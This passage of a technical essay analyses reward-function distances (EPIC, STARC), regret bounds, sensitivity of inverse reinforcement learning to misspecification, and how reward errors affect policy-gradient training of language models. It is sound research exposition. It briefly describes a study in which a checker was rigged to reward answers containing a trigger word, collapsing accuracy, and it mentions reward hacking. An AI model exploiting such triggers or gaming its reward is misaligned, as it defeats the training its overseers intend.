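Another option is to choose the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that this minimal L2 canonicalisation exists and is unique. It projects R orthogonally onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. It is usually a better choice for proofs than VAL because it preserves angles in those directions. Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it required too much computation, although in a small finite environment it is an ordinary least-squares problem.

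### Soundness and completeness

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for every true reward R and proxy R̂,

worst-case regret ≤ U · d(R, R̂).

A small distance then guarantees that no change of policy that the proxy accepts can lose much of the range of true returns. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that

worst-case regret ≥ L · d(R, R̂).

If a distance is complete, a large value guarantees that some change of policy substantially reduces the true return without reducing the proxy return. This guarantee excludes true rewards that give every policy the same return, since no proxy can cause regret under them. When both rewards are of this kind, completeness requires the distance between them to be zero.

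Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, so the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they order all policies the same way.

The proof of soundness uses the uniform bound. In a finite environment, all norms agree up to constant factors, so two rescaled rewards at distance d differ on any transition by at most a constant times d. The uniform bound then limits the loss in rescaled true return. Converting this loss back to the original units multiplies it by n(c(R)). The proof is therefore complete if n(c(R)) is at most a constant times the range of true returns.

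EPIC fails at this last step because some of its non-zero canonical rewards give every policy the same return. Their range of returns is zero, so no constant multiple of that range can bound their size. On STARC's canonical rewards, the range of returns is a norm, because only the zero reward gives every policy the same return.

### The angle between two rewards

Only the component of a reward parallel to the polytope of occupancy measures affects how policies compare. Let r be this component of the true reward, r̂ that of the proxy, and θ the angle between them. A change of policy corresponds to a vector v from one point of the polytope to another. The change reduces true return by −r · v, and it is acceptable under the proxy if r̂ · v ≥ 0.

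When θ is zero, the proxy accepts no change that loses true return. For larger angles up to 90°, the most harmful arrow of a given length is perpendicular to r̂, and it loses its length times ‖r‖ sin θ. No arrow is longer than the polytope's diameter, D. In the other direction, the polytope contains a ball of some diameter b, so an arrow of length b fits inside it whatever the direction. The greatest loss is therefore between b‖r‖ sin θ and D‖r‖ sin θ. By the same reasoning, the range of true returns is between b‖r‖ and D‖r‖. Dividing gives

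(b/D) sin θ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ (D/b) sin θ.

Beyond 90°, the proxy accepts an arrow pointing directly against r, so the worst-case regret is at least b/D.

In their completeness proof, Skalse and colleagues also find two policies inside such a ball with equal return under the proxy. A different canonicalisation, such as VAL, changes the angle between two rewards only by a limited factor, because an invertible linear map connects any two canonicalisations.

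### One choice among three actions

Suppose the agent chooses once among three actions with true rewards (1, 0, −1) and proxy rewards (0, 1, −1). A policy's occupancy measure is its three action probabilities, so the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action. The minimal L2 canonicalisation subtracts the mean reward, which is already zero for both. Each reward vector has length √2. After rescaling to length 1, the two vectors are at an angle of 60°, so they are 1 apart.

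Action 2 has the highest proxy reward, but its true reward is 0, and the highest true reward is 1. The optimal-policy regret is therefore 1, out of a range of 2. The worst-case regret comes from moving from action 1 to an even mix of actions 2 and 3. This move leaves the proxy return at 0 but lowers the true return from 1 to −0.5, a loss of 1.5 out of 2.

For this triangle, D/b is √3, so the geometric bounds on worst-case regret are 0.5 and 1.5. The actual value is 0.75. The upper bound is useless here because worst-case regret never exceeds 1.

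A second proxy, (1, −1, 0), ranks the best action first but swaps the other two. Like the first proxy, it is 60° from the true reward and has a worst-case regret of 0.75, which occurs when the policy moves from an even mix of actions 1 and 2 to action 3. But its optimal-policy regret is zero. The table lists both kinds of regret as a share of the range, along with L2 distances computed with three versions of VAL.

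| | Proxy (0, 1, −1) | Proxy (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-policy regret | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| VAL with a random policy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAL with "always action 1" | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| VAL with "always action 3" | 0.63 | 1.17 |

All three distances are sound and complete, but one ranks the proxies equally and the other two rank them in opposite orders. The distances differ only in the baseline policy in VAL, which the experimenter may choose freely.

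### What the constants hide

Any two sound and complete distances, d₁ and d₂, agree up to constant factors. Because d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, L₁d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their answer to how to measure the distance between rewards is essentially complete, and that a substantial improvement is unlikely.

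The conclusion is too strong because the constants can be very large. The same constants must hold for every pair of rewards in an environment, but they may differ between environments, and the theorems put no limit on their size.

Suppose an agent starts in state X with probability 0.999 and in state Y with probability 0.001, and never leaves its starting state. In each state it can choose left or right, and the reward for right is always the negative of the reward for left. The table compares three pairs of rewards. The L2 distance uses VAL with a random policy, and I is a distance defined below.

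| True reward for left (X, Y) | Proxy reward for left (X, Y) | L2 distance | I | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1.41 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.001, 1 | −0.001, 1 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row the proxy is wrong only in Y, where the agent hardly ever starts. In the second it is wrong in X. The L2 distance is the same in both rows because neither VAL nor the L2 norm depends on where the agent starts. The third row is more worrying because the reward for X is so small that it barely affects the L2 distance, but the agent is in X so often that this reward accounts for half of the range of returns. A proxy at distance 0.002 then has a worst-case regret of almost 1. The theorems still hold here, but with L at most about 0.0014 and U at least about 500.

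A distance that takes account of where policies go does much better. To compute I, divide each reward by its range of returns, subtract one from the other, and take the range of returns of the difference. This is a STARC distance, because the range is a norm on canonical rewards. When neither reward has a range of zero, it satisfies

I/2 ≤ worst-case regret ≤ I

in every finite environment. For the upper bound, take any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return. The rescaled true return can fall by no more than the return of the difference does, and that is at most I.

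For the lower bound, we shift the rescaled returns so that both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a policy has a true return of t and a smaller proxy return of p. Consider a mixture that follows the policy with the highest proxy return with probability p and the policy with the lowest true return with probability 1−p. The mixture has a proxy return of at least p and a true return of at most p, so switching to it doesn't lower the proxy return but loses at least t − p in true return. A symmetric argument covers policies whose proxy return is higher than their true return. The largest differences in the two directions add up to I, so one of them is at least I/2.

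Computing the ranges requires finding a best and a worst policy for each of the true reward, the proxy and their difference. In a large environment, this is the training that a distance was supposed to avoid. In a small environment, one can compute worst-case regret directly with a linear programme. The practical case for STARC therefore depends on versions that need less computation. The constants for these versions are unknown, and their correlation with regret varies with the choice of norms. For VAL, the correlation with optimal-policy regret in random environments ranged from 0.707 to 0.873.

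### Inverse reinforcement learning with a slightly wrong model

STARC has been more clearly useful in theory, where unknown constants matter less. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. No behavioural model is exactly right for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is slightly wrong.

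The STARC distance used here is half the L2 distance between two rewards after minimal L2 canonicalisation and rescaling. It is 0 when the rewards order policies the same way and 1 when they order them in opposite ways. EPIC would be useless here, because two rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution lead to the same demonstrations under all the usual models but can have an EPIC distance close to 1.

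One common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and β controls how strongly they favour actions with higher Q. If the model is right, the behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and S'-redistribution, so the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is zero. A wrong value of β only rescales the inferred reward, so the distance remains zero.

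More generally, the model keeps the error within ε exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational agent would with some reward within ε of their own. Skalse and Abate later corrected the formula for how much the reward can change under this condition. For ε = 0.05, the corrected formula allows a change of about 10% of the length of the canonical reward, not counting harmless changes. This is twice what the first version gave.

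The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no misspecification if the permitted error is small. Even when people do act optimally, we can't tell from their behavior whether their reward function is (1, 0, −1) or (1, −1, 0), which are 0.5 apart on this scale but have the same best action.

**Small errors in the observed policy.** Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 0.01. They pick the better one 50.25% of the time. If the reward were reversed, they would pick the same option 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the observed frequencies can reverse the inferred reward, putting it at a distance of 1 from the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that under every continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

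Excluding rewards close to zero by setting a minimum length does not ensure that similar Boltzmann-rational policies imply similar rewards, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them long without changing the behaviour. Setting positive lower and upper limits on the length after canonicalisation does ensure this, though how similar the rewards must be depends on the limits. The upper limit is needed because a person with very strong preferences almost always takes the best action, and so reveals little about how they rank the others.

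**A wrong discount factor.** Suppose a person can go straight to a goal for a reward of 0.5, or take a two-step detour with no reward. Adding 95 to the reward for the detour's first step and subtracting 100 from the reward for its second does not change the person's behaviour if their discount factor is 0.95, because the detour is still worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. But at a discount factor of 0.94, the detour is worth 95 − 0.94 × 100 = 1, which is better than going straight.

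An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.94 receives the same behaviour as input in both cases and infers the same reward. Under that discount factor, however, the two true rewards order the routes in opposite ways and are at distance 1. By the triangle inequality, the inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5, provided that actions affect where the agent goes. The result covers every behavioural model whose predicted behaviour stays the same when the reward is shaped, including all the common ones.

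The same limit of 0.5 applies if the algorithm has even a slightly wrong transition function, because of S'-redistribution. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves on a grid where each attempted move goes straight or along either neighbouring diagonal, with equal probability. One reward pays 1 for any move to the right, including diagonals, and −1 for any move to the left. Another pays −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid where every move goes straight, the second reward is the negative of the first.

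Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula it corresponds to an angle of 60°, the same as in the three-action example, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a very poor guarantee, because a constant reward is exactly 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies. An algorithm that ignored the demonstrations and always returned zero would meet it.

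These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and the reward functions that produce them may be implausible. In the detour example, two large rewards must almost cancel, and they must be larger when the two discount factors are closer together. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.949, the second reward would have to exceed 500 to outweigh a preference of 0.5. Someone who knows that the true reward function contains no such rewards can rule these cases out, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions in this way.

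It is less clear which restrictions would be enough. A reward that depends only on the state and action can't distinguish straight moves from diagonal ones, which rules out the grid example. But it can still contain shaping averaged over next states. That average changes with the transition function, so a similar ambiguity can remain.

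## How the learning algorithm decides which reward errors cost

Realised regret depends on the starting policy, the algorithm and the length of the run, but neither EPIC nor STARC takes these into account. No distance between two rewards can therefore predict realised regret in every case.

Suppose a language model can give two good responses to a prompt, A and B, each with a true reward of 1, and many bad ones with a true reward of 0. One proxy rewards only A and another rewards only B. A model that starts out giving A 10% of the time and B one time in a million learns quickly from the first proxy and hardly at all from the second. For a model with these probabilities swapped, the second proxy is better. Any distance from the true reward either ties the two proxies or ranks them in the same order for both models, so it cannot be right for both.

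Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy. They also trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that gave the best result differed between language models.

### How a response gains probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which reward errors matter for policy gradient, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected proxy reward fastest. The theory considers one prompt and a softmax policy, which gives each response a score called a logit and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If every response has its own independent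 logit, then

rate of change of the logit of y = π(y) · (r̂(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of response y, r̂(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the policy's current average proxy reward.

A response's logit rises when its proxy reward is above average. The rise is also proportional to the response's probability, so a common response slightly above average can gain faster than a rare one far above it.

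*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a similar pattern for errors in automatic checkers. In one study, Egashira and colleagues made a checker wrongly accept answers that contained a trigger. The damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger, multiplied by the extra reward it brought. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

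### Errors that cost nothing

Shang and colleagues identify two kinds of benign error. One is a proxy reward that is wrong but still below the policy's average proxy reward at the start of training. That average never falls during idealised training, so the response's own term in the equation stays negative throughout. For example, if the average starts at 0 and a bad response gets −0.5 instead of −1, its probability falls toward zero either way. But the error matters if the response is actually the best one.

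In a neural network, raising one logit also changes others. The general equation for the change in y's logit sums π(z)(r̂(z) − V), multiplied by the similarity between z and y, over every response z. A response with a low proxy reward can therefore gain probability if it resembles one with a high proxy reward.

The other benign kind is an error on a response that the starting policy rarely gives. Under the coverage bounds, such errors were the most dangerous, because those bounds allow for a policy that fully maximises the proxy. A short run of policy gradient may never reach the response. If its proxy reward is 1 above that of all other responses and its starting probability is one in a million, it needs at least 500,000 units of time to take over. (One unit is ten training steps at a learning rate of 0.1.)

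The theorem for this case limits the run's length. Suppose the errors are at most 2 and the policy should stay within 0.01 of the one that training on the true reward would produce. The theorem guarantees this for a run of one unit if the affected responses start with a total probability below about 5 in 10 million, and for a run of two units if that probability is below about 2 in 100 billion. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is too strict to certify a realistic run.

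### How hiding a mediocre response speeds up learning

Some reward errors help. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1 each. The policy starts with probability 0.05 on the best response, 0.5 on the mediocre one and 0.15 on each bad one, so its average reward is 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.

If we train on the true reward, the logit of the best response rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The logit of the mediocre response rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The best response therefore becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. In a numerical solution of the equations, its probability falls to about 0.0002 before it recovers. Meanwhile the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, and the average reward stays near 0.8 for more than 30,000 units of time, or 300,000 steps.

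Suppose the proxy gives the mediocre response −1 and is otherwise correct. The average proxy reward starts at −0.9. The logit of the best response rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and all the other logits fall. The policy gives the best response at least 90% of the time within 20 units, or 200 steps.

With all five responses weighted equally, this proxy's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.41. Its worst-case regret is 0.9 because it doesn't distinguish the mediocre response from the bad ones. But after 1,000 units of training on it, the realised regret is below 0.01, compared with 0.20 after the same amount of training on the true reward.

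Shang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two training times grows without limit as the starting probability p of the best response approaches zero. Training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), and training on the proxy takes at most a constant times 1/p. The exponents are close, so the ratio of these bounds doubles only when p falls by a factor of about 8,000. The theorem alone does not guarantee a large relative slowdown, although the slowdown is large in the example.

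To simplify, the theory considers a single prompt, a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features, and exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled responses. The theorem also assumes that training on one response does not directly change the logits of others. For the rewards in the example, the theorem requires the best response to start with a probability below about one in a million and the bad responses to start with a total probability of 4% to 8%. The example does not meet these conditions, so the evidence there is numerical. Experiments with sampled gradients gave similar results.

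The benefit also depends on how similar the mediocre response is to the best one. If training on the mediocre response lowers the logit of the best one, the delay is even longer and may be permanent. If the two are very similar, rewarding the mediocre response may be the only way for the policy to reach the best one.

The same theorem, with the two rewards swapped, describes a harmful error. A bad response that gets a mediocre proxy reward can stall training even if the proxy still ranks the best response first. Unlike reward hacking, this error causes no optimal-policy regret.

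Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to write responses that satisfied two constraints, one of which might be starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the other half. With other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked well and the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. Giving no reward for partly correct responses therefore works only if the policy finds a fully correct response early enough.

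### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues studied the variance of the proxy reward across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The logit equation shows why it matters. Under that equation, the average proxy reward rises at a rate of

Σ π(y)² (r̂(y) − V)²,

which is never more than the variance, Σ π(y)(r̂(y) − V)². If the proxy gives nearly the same reward to all the responses that the policy is likely to give, there is almost nothing to learn from.

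Razin and colleagues prove, again with exact gradients, that a low starting variance cannot grow quickly during training for standard language-model policies. Raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes at least a constant times the starting variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy.

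An accurate proxy can still produce low reward variance, because accuracy depends only on how the proxy ranks responses. Suppose a policy gives two responses about half the time each, and the proxy scores them 1 and 0.99. A third response, which the policy almost never gives, scores −1. The proxy may rank all three correctly, but the variance of its rewards under the policy is about 0.000025. Dividing the rewards by their range would not help, because the third response makes the range large.

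To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. Five were trained on different mixtures of data and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They made the sixth by shrinking the differences between true rewards without changing the ranking, so its accuracy was 100%. But after they put all the rewards on a common scale, its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

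Training on the sixth reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the experimenters designed to show the effect. During the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The advantage was temporary, because with longer training on a proxy, the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall.

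In the example with the mediocre response, starting variance would wrongly predict that the policy learns faster from the true reward. It is 0.82 under the true reward and 0.19 under the proxy, but the policy learns faster from the proxy. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance under the true reward collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre response.

### Reward scale under a KL penalty

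EPIC and STARC both ignore positive scaling. But language-model training often maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, and scaling the reward changes only the first part. The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ).

Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, their rewards differ by 1, and λ is 1. The odds of choosing the better response are then e to 1, a probability of 0.73. Doubling the reward while keeping λ the same raises the odds to e² to 1 and the probability to 0.88. If the true rewards also differ by 1, the regret falls from 0.27 to 0.12, although EPIC and STARC both give a distance of zero between the original and doubled reward functions. Halving λ would have the same effect as doubling the reward, so a distance could at best predict regret once the ratio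 of the reward's scale to λ is fixed.

GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, removes the dependence on reward scale. For each group of responses to the same prompt, it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every reward has no effect. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), leaving out the division makes the reward term similar to that of the usual KL-penalised objective, where scale matters.

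Random mistakes by a checker have the same effect as reducing the reward's scale. If a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer gets 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4. The average reward is 0.2 times the true reward plus 0.4, so its distance from the true reward is zero. The theory that Gupta and Joshi describe predicts that learning without a penalty will be five times slower. With the KL penalty from the example, the probability of the better response falls from 0.73 to 0.55, and longer training does not raise it.

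Gupta and Joshi find that random reward errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. The effect of errors also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the theory does not predict.

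In one study, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards on the same test, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Other model families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each update, amplified a style of reasoning the model already favoured. Another is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement. If clipping is the cause, most of the gain came from the algorithm, but the test questions may have leaked, so the result is only weak evidence for the algorithm's role.

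### Stopping before the proxy is fully optimised

Training on an imperfect proxy reward may raise the true return at first and lower it later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the polytope of occupancy measures. Training roughly follows the path along which the proxy return rises fastest. Inside the polytope, this path points in the proxy's direction, so the true return also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn, and the true return may fall along the new direction.

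In the three-action example from the discussion of STARC, the true rewards are (1, 0, −1) and the proxy rewards are (0, 1, −1). The policy starts by choosing all three actions equally often. Training first moves probability from action 3 to action 2, which raises the true return from 0 to 1/3. Once action 3 has zero probability, training moves probability from action 1 to action 2, and the true return falls back to 0. Stopping before this second stage leaves a regret of 2/3, compared with 1 if training runs to the end.

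Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy, assuming its angle with the true reward is at most θ. If a policy change makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ, so the change might lower the true return once φ + θ exceeds 90°. The proxy return rises by ‖r̂‖ cos φ per unit of distance moved through the polytope, so the rule is to stop when this rate falls below ‖r̂‖ sin θ.

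In the example, θ is 60° and ‖r̂‖ is √2, so the threshold is 1.22. The rate drops from 1.41 to 0.71 at the turn, so the rule stops training exactly when the true return is highest.

The proxy (1, −1, 0) is also 60° from the true reward, and the rates before and after the turn are the same. The rule again stops at a true return of 1/3, but this time further training would have raised it to 1. We can't tell from the angle which kind of proxy we have, so a rule that protects against the first kind must give up reward with the second.

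In experiments on small environments with randomly generated rewards, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss from using it ranged from 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. In the cases without a fall, stopping early could only lose reward. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

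The rule needs an upper limit on the angle, and this angle is a STARC distance. The distance is therefore still useful as an input to training, even though it does not predict the result on its own. If the assumed limit is too small, the policy may lose as much true return as it would without the rule.

### The same error with a different start or optimiser

The effect of a reward error depends on the learning algorithm, which is also a reason to compare reward functions using a distance. Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that separates faults in the reward from faults in the optimiser, and a measure designed for one optimiser may be misleading for another.

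The table illustrates the problem by giving realised regret in three settings for the proxy that hides the mediocre response. In the second, the best response starts with a probability of one in a million, and the mediocre response and the bad ones share the rest equally. The third uses the original starting policy but replaces training with best-of-four sampling, which draws four responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

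| Setting | True reward | Proxy that hides the mediocre response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, best response starts at 0.05 | 0.20 | below 0.01 |
| Policy gradient, best response starts at one in a million | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Best-of-four sampling, best response starts at 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The error helps in only one of the three settings, the policy-gradient run with the more common best response. Both policy-gradient runs last 1,000 units of time. When the best response is rarer, the proxy gives −1 to almost every response the policy produces, so the policy hardly changes. In best-of-four sampling, when the best response is missing from the sample, the proxy scores the mediocre response no higher than a bad one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, unlike for policy gradient.

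Worst-case regret also covers runs that stop early, as long as their proxy return is no lower at the end than at the start. A small STARC distance can therefore limit how much true return such a run loses, whatever the algorithm. It does not limit how long the policy takes to improve, so training on the true reward can stall at 0.8 even though the distance is zero. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one may allow more permissive distances.

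## Which regret to predict, and in which environment

EPIC and STARC each come with a theorem that a small distance limits regret. The two upper bounds measure regret on different scales and apply to different sets of environments, so STARC's bound does not simply replace EPIC's. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents STARC as the next step after EPIC, adding a lower bound to EPIC's upper bound.

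### Two scales for the same loss

EPIC's bound limits the lost return relative to ‖R‖₂, the L2 norm of the true reward function over transitions in the coverage distribution, while STARC's bound limits the lost return relative to the range of true returns that policies can achieve in one environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove three theorems about EPIC. The first extends its regret bound to every change from π₁ to π₂ that does not lower the proxy return:

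J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · ‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC.

For given states, actions and discount factor, the same constant U works for every transition function and starting distribution, because the proof uses the uniform bound, which holds for any dynamics.

The second theorem is that the guarantee fails if the range of true returns replaces ‖R‖₂. EPIC is not sound in any environment, because two rewards can be arbitrarily close while relying on the proxy loses the entire range of true returns. The third theorem is that EPIC is also not complete, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that order all policies the same way. All three theorems also apply to "EPIC-like" distances, which remove shaping and scale but not S'-redistribution. An earlier workshop paper, *A general framework for reward function distances*, similarly criticized EPIC and DARD (the variant that uses a model of the environment)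 as ad hoc and prone to serious pathologies in some settings.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the range is a better scale than ‖R‖₂. If a policy loses ε and the range is only slightly larger than ε, the policy has lost nearly as much as it could, however large ‖R‖₂ is.

This is right for the earlier task with a goal 50 steps away, where discounting made the range tiny and losing all of it meant never reaching the goal. But a range can also be small because little is at stake. Suppose a robot chooses between two safe routes, one of which takes a second longer, and its reward function includes a penalty of 1,000 for a collision that cannot happen on either route. Choosing the slower route loses the entire range, though most people would consider the loss trivial. When the reward is in meaningful units, such as seconds or money, the raw loss may be more useful than its share of the range.

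### Opposite rewards at a small EPIC distance

The two-state example from the discussion of EPIC shows how soundness can fail. An agent moves between X and Y with the actions "go to X" and "go to Y", which always succeed, and γ is 0.9. The true reward is now 1 for a step that ends in Y and −1 for a step that ends in X, and the proxy reverses these values. Both rewards also give −10 if the agent ends in the state it did not choose. A programmer might add such a penalty to catch errors in a simulator.

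The penalty never affects a return, because the four transitions that trigger it are impossible. The best policy for the proxy always goes to X, which gives a true return of −10 instead of 10, so its regret is the entire range of true returns.

The shared penalty depends on the action as well as the two states, so it is not a shaping term and EPIC's canonicalisation does not remove it. With uniform coverage of all eight transitions, the canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.96, so the EPIC distance is 0.14. Raising the penalty to 100 reduces the distance to 0.014. The penalty does not affect STARC distances, which treat the rewards as exact opposites.

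EPIC's bound still holds. When the penalty rises from 10 to 100, the distance becomes ten times smaller but ‖R‖₂ becomes ten times larger. With the constants from the original theorem, the bound is about 1,270 at a penalty of 10 and 1,280 at a penalty of 100, while the actual loss is 20 in both cases.

Limiting coverage to the four possible transitions fixes this example. On these transitions, canonicalisation turns the penalty into a constant, which correlation ignores, so the EPIC distance rises to 1. This works only because the penalty is the same in both states. Suppose instead that both rewards give −20 for an impossible transition from Y and 0 for one from X. The possible transitions then have the following rewards.

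| Transition | True reward | Proxy reward | Canonical true reward | Canonical proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | −1 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Y to X | −1 | 1 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | −1 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.98 on these four transitions alone, and the distance is 0.11. The impossible transitions still affect the distance through g(s), the average reward for leaving s, which EPIC computes as if any action could lead to any state. This average is −10 in Y and 0 in X for both rewards, so canonicalisation adds the same large shaping term to each. Gleave and colleagues define the coverage distribution separately from the distributions used for canonicalisation, so restricting coverage does not change these averages.

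The failure cannot happen in this form if the reward depends only on the current state. For a reward r(s) with average r̄, EPIC's canonical reward simplifies to γ(r(s') − r̄), so impossible transitions have no values of their own that two rewards could share. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this state-only form of EPIC to score predicted rewards in its benchmark, which reduces EPIC to a correlation between the predicted rewards and the rewards they are compared with. Opposite state rewards can still appear similar if they share a large component that no policy can influence, such as a reward for good weather.

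### Environments that may change

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. They argue that no distance can give one in arbitrary environments, because actions make no difference in some of them.

This defence does not apply to the earlier pair of rewards, which Skalse and colleagues use to prove their third theorem. The two rewards swap the values 1 and 0.5 between two outcomes of one action, and no change of dynamics could make that difference matter. Yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.36 with two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage.

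The pair is rather special, though. Both reward functions could also give 0.75 for a second action in the same state. They would then disagree about which action to take in an environment where both actions led back to that state, if the first action's reward for doing so was 1 under one function and 0.5 under the other. The theorem therefore shows that a large EPIC distance can be a false alarm, but not that it usually is.

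A better argument for EPIC is that the environment may change after the comparison. In the example where both rewards give −10 for ending up in the wrong state, suppose a fault makes "go to Y" lead to X. Choosing "go to Y" now earns −10 under both rewards, while "go to X" earns −1 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. Both rewards rank policies by how often they choose "go to X", so the regret is zero. The EPIC distance of 0.14 predicts regret in the new environment better than a STARC distance computed in the old one, since that distance is at its maximum.

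Skalse and colleagues answer that one can compute STARC with the transition function of the deployment environment, which gives the correct distance of zero in the example. VAL, the canonicalisation that replaces each reward with an advantage, needs only samples of transitions, so they do not consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation. This answer is convincing when a simulator or a pilot deployment is available, but it does not help with a fault nobody anticipated. One could compute the distance in several plausible environments and keep the largest, but the guarantee would cover only those environments.

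A distance can limit the share of the range lost in every environment at once only if it stays large even for rewards that are almost identical. Suppose two rewards agree on every state except A and B. The true reward gives 1 for A and 0.99 for B, and the proxy gives 0.99 for A and 1 for B. In an environment where the agent's only choice is between A and B, optimizing the proxy loses the entire range, and this is still true if the gap shrinks from 0.01 to a millionth. A useful guarantee for all environments therefore needs a scale like ‖R‖₂, which stays the same whatever options the agent has, while a guarantee about the range needs a particular environment or a limited set of them.

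### The test of 223 measures

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances in 192 random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. Each action could realistically lead to only about five of the 32 states on average, because otherwise the choice of action would have made little difference.

The experiment used 16 pairs of random reward functions in each environment. It moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the reward at each step, for a total of 49,152 comparisons across all environments. Without the intermediate steps, nearly all pairs would have been close to orthogonal, so the distances would have varied little.

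The 223 measures were regret itself and 222 distances. Each distance combined one of six canonicalisations, one of seven ways to rescale the rewards and one of six ways to compare them. The canonicalisations and rescalings each included "none" as an option, and some combinations were left out. The table gives the correlation with regret for five of the canonicalisations, using the same norm for rescaling and comparison. L1 adds up absolute values. The weighted norms multiply each transition's contribution by its probability, so impossible transitions contribute nothing.

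| Canonicalisation | L2 | L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.598 |
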